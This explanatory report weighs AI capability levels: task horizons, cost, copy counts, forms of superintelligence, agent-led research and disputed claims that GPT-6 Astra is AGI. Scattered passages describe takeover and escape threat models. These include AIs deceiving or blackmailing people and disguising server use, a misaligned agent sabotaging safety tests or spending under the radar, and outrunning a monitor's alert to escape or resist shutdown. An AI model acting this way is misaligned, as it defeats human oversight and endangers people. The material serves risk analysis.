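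Horizons also appear to be much shorter for everyday work. In October, the agents at OpenAI succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, which implies a 50% horizon of at most a few hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but OpenAI's own figures also point to a large gap.

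Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall at Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index. Six models attempted tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

For some work, though, METR's horizons understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that by March 2026 agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code into instructions for a computer. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The agents did them imperfectly, but better than their measured horizons implied. The specifications were extremely precise, so the agents could keep checking their work against them.

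An analyst could therefore ask how easily an AI can check whether a harmful plan is working. An agent that breaks into a server gets immediate confirmation, so hacking resembles METR's tasks. An agent that tries to win a regulator's trust gets slow feedback that is hard to interpret, so METR's horizon probably overstates how well it would do. Sabotaging safety tests is in between, because the agent can check that a test still runs but not whether a reviewer has become suspicious.

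### The horizon that would replace an engineer

Forecasters hoped to use horizons to predict the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that a company would value above its software engineers. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for such forecasts, despite its flaws. But they had to guess what horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo had just cut his estimate of that horizon, measured at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

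If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, that change would bring AC forward by less than six months. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling time stays the same. At a constant 3.6 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow about a thousandfold in three years, to roughly 14 years of full-time work. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into the same three years (3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months), and the horizon would become infinite.

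An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI's success rate never fell below 50%, however long the task. Cotra describes how this might happen. One person usually has to do a one-hour debugging task alone, because each step depends on the one before, but a team can divide up a month-long project, and a multi-year project is mostly a collection of shorter ones. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide up a project of any size for the others.

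Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that they can't write down. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for a team without that understanding might itself take two months. But she expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, and suspects that the idea of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work. One of her colleagues has suggested instead measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team.

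The AI Futures Project later preferred coding uplift, partly because it was hard to guess the horizon an AC would need. Its forecasters also weren't sure that any finite horizon would correspond to an AC, and they disagreed less about the future shape of the uplift trend than about that of the horizon trend. They kept horizons as one of three methods, alongside uplift and AI companies' revenue, because horizons are easier to measure than uplift and more informative about coding ability than revenue.

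## How do cost, speed and number of copies change what a level means?

A time horizon is reported at a given success rate, but it doesn't include what the AI costs to run. An AI that can do a 27-hour task for $50 poses different risks from one that needs $50,000, and either is more worrying if someone can run a million copies.

### One model, many scores

Every capability test has a budget, whether or not the testers report it. Developers can raise a model's score without changing the model by letting it reason for longer, giving it more attempts or putting it in a better harness. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

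GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from a larger set of trials. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation behind the test, reports twelve combinations of harness and reasoning effort. In the standard harness, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays, while the "provider adapter" keeps its reasoning for it and condenses long conversations. These are eight of the results, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

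| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort made a very large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Spending more didn't reliably help. Of the runs with the standard harness, the best was also the cheapest, perhaps because a model that reasons longer before each move wastes fewer moves.

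An earlier model had shown the same sensitivity. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol improved once the company let it keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A threat model usually needs the adapter result, since an attacker has no reason to use the testers' harness, and an agent working inside an AI company probably has the best harness available.

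### A level in five parts

A capability level could include its budget if analysts wrote it in five parts:

1. the task, including the harness and any human help
2. the success rate
3. the cost of an attempt
4. the time it takes
5. the number of copies working at once.

Claude's attack on HAWK shows how much of this information a real case can provide. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is authentic, and it was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken it. The details below come from Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

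| Part | What Anthropic reported | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and verify an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size, using published papers, mathematical software and occasional guidance from one researcher | Whether the model could have done it alone |
| Success rate | One success | The number of failures, on HAWK or on similar schemes |
| Cost | About $100,000 at the prices customers pay | The cost of the researcher's time and of any failed attempts |
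| Time | About 60 hours | How long another attempt would take |
| Copies | Several agents working together | How many |

The missing success rate matters most. A model that finds such an attack in only 5% of attempts could still succeed on its first, but the expected cost of a success would be $2 million ($100,000 / 0.05). The true rate could be even lower, because a company is more likely to publicise a success than a failure. Anthropic later found attacks on weakened versions of several other ciphers, which makes a pure fluke unlikely, but it hasn't published how many targets it tried.

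The wording of the task matters too, because "can break HAWK" would be an exaggeration. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, a factor of about 67 million, but larger keys remain impractical to attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), from a cryptography blog, says the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. A similar budget might achieve nothing against a scheme for which no such tools exist.

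The researcher's contribution was small, but its cost is hard to estimate. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science, though not in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Checking an AI's work can also take longer than producing it. In one project, Claude took about a week to improve an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to verify because people could run it. The cost and time in a capability level should include such checks if the threat depends on someone knowing that the result is right, but not if the attacker can just try it, as a thief can with a stolen key.

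### Counting copies

The number of copies that someone can run is the available computation divided by what one copy uses. Karnofsky works through an example in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposes that a company has just trained the first AI able to do roughly anything that a person working remotely can do, and then uses the same computing power to run it. He makes two assumptions:

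- Training took 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations.
- One copy uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second.

Dividing the first by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work. A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the company could run about 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky based both inputs on Cotra's 2020 report, adjusted for human-level AI arriving around 2036. The second input is a tenth of her central estimate for running such an AI. Changing only that input to her central estimate would leave 30 million copies, though Karnofsky notes that adopting all of her central assumptions would increase the total.

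### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky uses this calculation to argue that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He asks what would happen if systems with human-like skills coordinated to overthrow people, leaving aside whether they would want to.

Three hundred million copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it, until there were billions.

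The AIs would still need servers that people couldn't or wouldn't switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they might bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. From a safe base, they could develop weapons, build robots and break into other computer systems. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from peace to open fighting very quickly.

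Restricting AI to a few copies wouldn't necessarily prevent this. A single escaped copy could break into enough servers to copy itself, recruit human allies and grow from there.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a more famous phrase for AI in large numbers, "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which *Counting AGIs* quotes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes AI that can work on its own for days or weeks. He expects that by about 2027 the computers that trained it will be able to run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10–100 times human speed. Unlike Karnofsky, he assumes exceptional ability as well as large numbers, so his phrase describes several prerequisites at once.

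### What current hardware could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the AI chips that manufacturers can build with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. They count each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the range for leading models at 33–171 million agents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is more specific. It covers only the leading company and forecasts the number of copies, their speed and their share of the company's computing power.

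| Estimate | Hardware | Copies at once | Speed or working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | One company's, about 2036 | 300 million | Treats a copy as roughly one worker |
| Amodei | One company's, about 2027 | Millions | 10–100 times human speed |
| AI 2027 | 6% of the leading company's, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human speed |
| Li and Bye, leading models | The world's, memory shipped 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | As many hours as 140–700 million full-time employees |
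| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | The same | 1.9 billion | As many hours as 8 billion full-time employees |

Karnofsky's 300 million copies are about two to nine times as many as all this hardware could run with leading models, and he assumes that one company would run them all. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If one company had a tenth of the new hardware, it could run about 3–17 million copies, which fits Amodei's "millions". If those copies worked at 10–100 times human speed, they would do as much thinking as 30 million to 1.7 billion people. Karnofsky's figure is therefore too high for the number of copies, but plausible for the number of people whose work they could do.

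*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI alone could deploy tens of millions of digital workers in 2025, but only for a narrow set of tasks. The figure is so high partly because it counts human-equivalent workers. Large numbers of copies have arrived long before 2036. The harder question is whether each copy can match a person at almost any remote job, which Karnofsky's argument also requires. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, 41.3%, suggests that they can't yet.

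Dividing by operations also gives only a rough count of copies, because memory and software affect how many a chip can run. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth in the capacity to run agents with a 2.6-fold increase in raw computing power, so counting only operations would have missed much of the increase.

### What extra copies add

A million copies of a model are less useful than a million different people if the copies all make the same mistakes. Suppose a thousand copies look for a flaw in some software, and each has a 1% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, at least one copy will almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99.99%). But suppose instead that every copy misses the same half of all such flaws and has a 2% chance of finding any other flaw. Each copy still has a 1% chance on average, but the thousand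 together have only about a 50% chance, and a million would do no better.

Anthropic saw signs of both situations. In the AES project, Claude ended its first runs by concluding that there was nothing easy to find because AES is so heavily studied. More copies with the same instructions might well have reached the same conclusion. After a researcher told Claude that models tended to give up on the problem, it rewrote the harness to search for new ideas and began to make progress. In the HAWK project, by contrast, one agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

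Copies also have to divide up their work and combine the results. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mainly add speed and that they very quickly become less useful for solving harder problems. He notes that, per researcher, OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. A shortage of computing power could also limit experiments, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordination, and Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like.

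The Hugging Face attack is evidence on the other side, because about 700 agents worked together without anyone planning it. But breaking into computers is unusually easy to divide among agents, since they can try many ways in at once and only one has to succeed. The argument from numbers is much stronger for threats like this than for a plan in which each step depends on the last.

Some steps don't get faster however many copies work on them. Amodei accepts that his AIs might have to wait for the physical world, or for other software, to respond. If developing a pathogen took ten days of thinking and 90 days of growing cells, a million fast copies might eliminate the ten days of thinking but would still have to wait 90 days for the cells to grow. The HAWK attack didn't involve this kind of wait, because the agents could test their ideas on a computer. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs could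 steal passwords at digital speed, but they would need factories and materials to build robots and weapons.

Running copies for research takes chips that could serve paying customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a company might have to turn customers away to run ten million copies on its own research. Li and Bye consider the opposite possibility, that companies are building hardware faster than demand will grow, which would leave many chips free for extra copies.

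A shortage wouldn't refute Karnofsky's argument, because he expects people to run most of the copies for profit. Those copies would be busy answering questions and writing software for customers. To pursue a plan of their own, they would have to neglect that work without anyone noticing, or do both at once. A threat model should therefore state how many copies are free to work on the harmful task, which may be far fewer than the number running.

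### When the price falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes a case where the price fell faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop.

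Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. They also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Adjusted for quality, advertised prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly by half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. The estimated rate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, though. It moved by 0.49 log points a year when Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data, although the ranking of models barely changed.

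The studies probably disagree partly because they track different things. Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu studies prices across more than 3,000 models. An attacker who is free to choose a model will want the cheapest, but will have to pay for a completed attack, not just for correct answers to exam questions.

Estimates of a threat depend heavily on the assumed rate of price decline. If an attack like the one on HAWK costs $100,000 now, a 13-fold annual fall would bring it to about $7,700 in one year and $600 in two. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, it would cost about $23,000 after two years, and if the price per task has stopped falling, it would still cost $100,000. Nobody has measured which rate applies to finding flaws in cryptography.

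A threshold set only by capability doesn't take price into account. Suppose a company's threshold is "can find a serious flaw in a signature scheme that experts have reviewed". Claude Mythos Preview arguably met it in 2026, at a price a company or a government could afford. If a later model made the same ability affordable to a teenager, many more people could misuse it, but that model would only meet the same threshold.

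Something similar has happened with hacking. Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in almost every program it was given. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) then reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. The main changes were in the price of the ability and who could get it.

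Policies could deal with this by attaching a price to each threshold, so that "one success per $100,000" and "one success per $1,000" require different protections. Developers could also test with a larger budget than they expect an attacker to have. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that reasoning models perform better when more is spent on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a test with 13 times an attacker's budget shows roughly what that attacker could afford a year later. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, the same test would give about three and a half years' warning.

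A misaligned agent inside an AI company spends the company's money, so it is limited to what it can spend without raising suspicion. Suppose that limit is $500 per assignment. If prices fell 13-fold a year for two years, $500 would then buy what costs about $84,500 today, which is close to the reported cost of the HAWK attack.

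## Does a threat need a faster, a more numerous or a smarter superintelligence?

An AI system could outdo people by running as many copies, by thinking faster or by thinking better. Nick Bostrom separated these advantages in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A threat model with a step that "needs superintelligence" should specify which advantage the step needs, because a system could have one without the others.

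### Bostrom's three forms

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. According to his book, as quoted in the blog post *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

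A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. People could improve it by adding minds or organising them better. Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Collective superintelligence*, requires the whole to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains.

A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the work they can do. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between people and other animals, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to his chapter for a 2014 reading group. Presumably, neither a chimpanzee that thought a million times faster nor a million chimpanzees would prove a theorem.

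Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. A fast mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a better one, a large collective could divide up the same research, and a brilliant mind could design faster chips. He says the three forms have the same *indirect reach* but differ in *direct reach*, meaning the tasks each is good at without first building something else.

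For a forecast of the distant future, it may be enough that one kind of superintelligence could eventually build another. A threat model has to include building it as a separate step with its own prerequisites. A fast but otherwise ordinary AI trying to build a smarter one would need chips, time and freedom from supervision, and its developer might notice the attempt.

### Acting before people can respond

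Suppose a monitor flags odd behaviour by an AI agent, and the person on duty takes ten minutes to read the alert and cut off the agent's access. An agent that thinks ten times as fast as a person has the equivalent of 100 minutes to find a way out. At 10,000 times human speed, it has the equivalent of 69 days. Speed could therefore decide whether an agent escapes before anyone intervenes. But some steps, such as copying a large file over a network, take just as long however fast the agent thinks. An automatic cut-off that acted within a tenth of a second would also leave even the faster agent only about 17 minutes' worth of thought.

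Speed doesn't help with a step that depends on a slow institution. If an AI needs a company's board to give it control of a data centre, and the board meets every three months, the AI may have to wait three months. For an AI running at 10,000 times human speed, that would be like a human waiting 2,500 years.

Slow institutions also weaken the people's defences. *Superintelligence 5* points out that an employee of the retailer Target can react to a shoplifter at once, but the company may have spent months or years developing the procedures that put the employee there. An organisation can respond quickly to a threat it has prepared for, but an unfamiliar one might be over before the organisation has begun to think about it.

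Physical experiments are another bottleneck. Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch has historically taken months per target, and laboratory tests still take weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. If design took three months and testing took three weeks, designing the binder instantly would make each round only about five times as fast. Several rounds might also be needed, since the share of designs that worked in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* ranged from 90% for one target to zero for another.

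### Working on many fronts

*Superintelligence 5* argues that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. That would include breaking into 5,000 companies on the same night, a plan that seems to call for a collective. A mind running at 5,000 times human speed could attend to each company in turn and still give it as much thought as a full-time human hacker would. It would also avoid the overhead of communication between separate minds. A collective couldn't always match a speed superintelligence, because some tasks are hard to divide. For example, ten people searching the internet separately for a fact would find it only a little sooner than one person would, while one person thinking ten times as fast would find it ten times as quickly.

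The guide mentions that groups may benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches. Numbers have another advantage in a threat model, where people are trying to stop the system. If a single fast mind runs in one data centre, its operators can end all 5,000 break-ins by switching it off. Copies spread across many countries could lose half their number and continue. If a threat model includes the step of surviving a partial shutdown, it therefore requires many copies, or at least a system that doesn't depend on one place.

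Extra copies make it harder to keep a plan secret. If each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing the plan in a given week, a single copy has a 99.9% chance of keeping it secret that week, but 1,000 copies have only about a 37% chance.

Coordination also becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A group of 950 agents contains about 450,000 pairs, so they can't all keep one another informed. They need managers or shared notes, and both leave out some information.

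Human science offers some evidence on what extra minds achieve, though it is hard to interpret. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted advances on four lists of major discoveries and argued that the total stayed roughly constant from 1800 to 2000, while the number of scientists grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. He blamed poor organisation, because a field can read and build on only so much work. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries come first. Each of his own experiments had been much more complicated than the last. He also doubted that science could keep up its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

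Both explanations fit the same flat total, and the counts were informal. But the two explanations have different implications for a collective of AIs. If the problem is organisation, copies that share information better than scientists do could achieve far more than the historical record suggests. If discoveries are getting harder, a collective would need more and more copies to keep up the same pace.

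### Finding what no human group would find

Some steps might require an idea that people would never have, however many of them worked on it. An example is breaking a form of encryption that experts have studied for decades and that resists all known attacks. AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is at least a hint of this ability, because experts had failed to settle the question for more than 20 years. It also shows that people may be able to follow an argument they hadn't managed to find.

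A system that is 10,000 times faster than a person may still be no substitute for a quality superintelligence. In principle, a person with enough paper and time could carry out any computation by hand, including a quality superintelligence's reasoning, so one could regard quality as an extreme form of speed. But if the work would take a person a billion years, the faster system would still need 100,000 years.

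Even a brilliant mind can't deduce a fact if the evidence available to it fits several possibilities equally well. Suppose a data centre has a manual power switch that nobody has mentioned in writing. An AI planning to resist a shutdown could guess that such switches are common, but it couldn't deduce that this building has one. To find out, it would have to get someone to look or gain access to a camera.

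Sometimes the data exist but are hard to retrieve. Anthropic's *Agents in biology* describes a case in which researchers asked AI agents to collect genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a large database. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a conventional program for retrieving the sequences. A threat model may therefore sometimes specify a smarter AI when an ordinary AI with a better tool would be enough.

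### How much better than whom?

Definitions of superintelligence also differ on whom the system has to beat. Google DeepMind's top level requires a system to outperform every individual human at most tasks. Bostrom's general definition requires it to *greatly* outperform the best human minds, and he also compares collective systems with existing groups. Ngo usually reserves "superintelligence" for a system that could beat all 8 billion people working together for a year.

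The choice matters because a group can do things no individual could, as when a large corporation designs an airliner. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations fit collective superintelligence best of Bostrom's three forms, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than current human groups.

The table applies the definitions to two imaginary AI systems. One is slightly better than the best person at every cognitive task, but runs as a single copy at human speed. The other is an emulation of a competent lawyer running at 10,000 times human speed.

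| Definition | Slightly better than the best person at everything | Competent lawyer at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Passes | Depends on whether the tests have time limits |
| Bostrom | Fails, because its lead is too small | Passes, as a speed superintelligence |
| Ngo | Fails, because billions of people could divide up the work | Fails if it also has a year, except perhaps on work that people can't divide |

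In a year the emulated lawyer would do 10,000 person-years of work, while humanity could do 8 billion. Ngo's original definition sets no time limit for the AI, so on a strict reading the lawyer's speed doesn't count.

The first system would be a serious concern if a threat required outwitting a particular expert, and the second if a threat required acting faster than a security team. Neither could beat a united humanity at most tasks, but a real attacker would rarely face one, since most people would be asleep, unaware of the attack or busy. Ngo's definition therefore requires much more capability than many threats do. Karnofsky's argument that large numbers of human-level AIs could defeat humanity doesn't require any single copy to meet any of the three definitions.

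### Anthropic's 950 agents

A search that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how far a larger number of agents can substitute for smarter ones. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the search worked. Anthropic gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, which may not all have run at once, the agents scored 3,564 candidates and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

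One report described ART, Anthropic's name for a system found in viruses that infect bacteria. It has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats resembling those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. An agent noticed the repeats "by eye" during a side investigation, while looking at the raw DNA around an unusual enzyme. Before writing its report, it counted the repeats and checked whether any known system or published paper contained something similar.

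Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, explain why using many agents helped. Conventional search software finds only the kinds of novelty that its programmers specified in advance. A human expert can notice anything odd, but can't read billions of sequences. The agents could look for oddities in far more sequences than experts can read. Bostrom expects collectives to excel at this kind of work, because agents can examine many candidates in parallel and check each one separately.

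The novelty of the find is in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic implied. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its molecular biology team can't see them.

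If Mestre's team did find the repeats first, a small group of people could make the discovery, and the search is evidence of what numbers and speed can achieve rather than of superhuman insight. Comparing 21.5 hours with four years would exaggerate the agents' speed advantage, though, because Mestre's team was studying the enzymes as well as looking for them. If his unpublished work had influenced the model, the search would be weaker evidence even of an ability to notice new things. The agent's step-by-step record suggests that it noticed the pattern for itself, but doesn't rule out that something in its training had prepared it to.

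People also contributed more to the whole project than to the search. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as having "only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report divides the work into two phases. The agents ran the search without human intervention, and then the scientists directed the analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. The scientists also did all the laboratory work.

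Nobody knows what ART does, and Anthropic hasn't shown that its enzyme is active. In a widely shared post, a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review). Another 950 sessions with the same database might find more odd clusters, but they probably wouldn't show what ART does without further experiments.

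Large numbers of agents could be enough for a threat whose hardest step is a search, such as finding one exploitable flaw among millions of programs, even if no agent were better than a good specialist. Adding agents would help much less if the hardest step were predicting how an entirely new virus would spread, because the necessary data might not exist.

The agents that reviewed the work also ran the same model as the agents that did it, so both may have overlooked the same things. Nobody knows how many equally odd patterns went unnoticed in all 949 sessions. Anthropic could get some idea by repeating the search with another company's model and counting the patterns that only one of the two models found.

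## How is it settled whether a level has been reached?

Nobody has the job of deciding whether an AI system has reached AGI or superintelligence. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that AGI has no agreed definition, no independent test and no regulator to certify it. In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry said AGI had arrived, or probably had.

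### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quotes in its title Greg Brockman's greeting to journalists that day. Brockman was less definite than the greeting suggests. He expected people to look back in a few years and date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". OpenAI had once imagined that AGI would arrive at a moment everyone would recognise, but he now thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

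Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. These interests are a good reason to ask what standard Huang was using, though they don't make him wrong.

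Jensen Huang gave no test for AGI in his September post. He didn't mention his definition from March, which was the ability to create a $1 billion company (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), and nobody had shown that Astra could do that. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on an earnings call in late August he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI was already here for certain tasks. AGI for certain tasks is close to a contradiction, since the G stands for "general".

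Accounts differ on what Brockman meant. AGI Society found no definition in his statement. The Next Web reports that he used "generally smarter than humans" and attributes the phrase to OpenAI's charter. But the charter's definition requires a high degree of autonomy and better-than-human performance at most economically valuable work, and Information Age treats the "smarter" wording as a separate OpenAI definition. Astra may well be smarter than most people in some sense, but it matched paid professionals on only about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to reconcile with outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

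### Comparing Astra with the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded on September 10 by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test (making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen) and the Employment Test (doing the jobs people are paid for).

For some of the tests, including the imitation game, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other abilities. Its available scores were uneven, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Astra had done best on ARC-AGI-3, where it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

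The comparison is useful mainly for identifying missing evidence. It can't settle whether a system has reached the level, because a system that can't make coffee passes or fails depending on whether the level requires that task.

### Ten tasks chosen in advance

One of the proposed tests already had a pass mark. On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus is a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

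| Who could be expected to do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

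The bet specifies several things that most capability levels leave out. Each task has a budget of roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Ten separate systems can't share the work, although some tailoring is acceptable. A panel that both men approve will decide, and it can take months to do so.

On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew no AI had passed any of the ten. Four days later, the Chinese financial news site 金融界 put Astra's total at one or two in *“AGI时代”真的来了？* (2026). Neither figure came from the panel, and both predate the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. That result is in a field with no Nobel Prize, and to count it the judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery and whether this one is of Nobel calibre.

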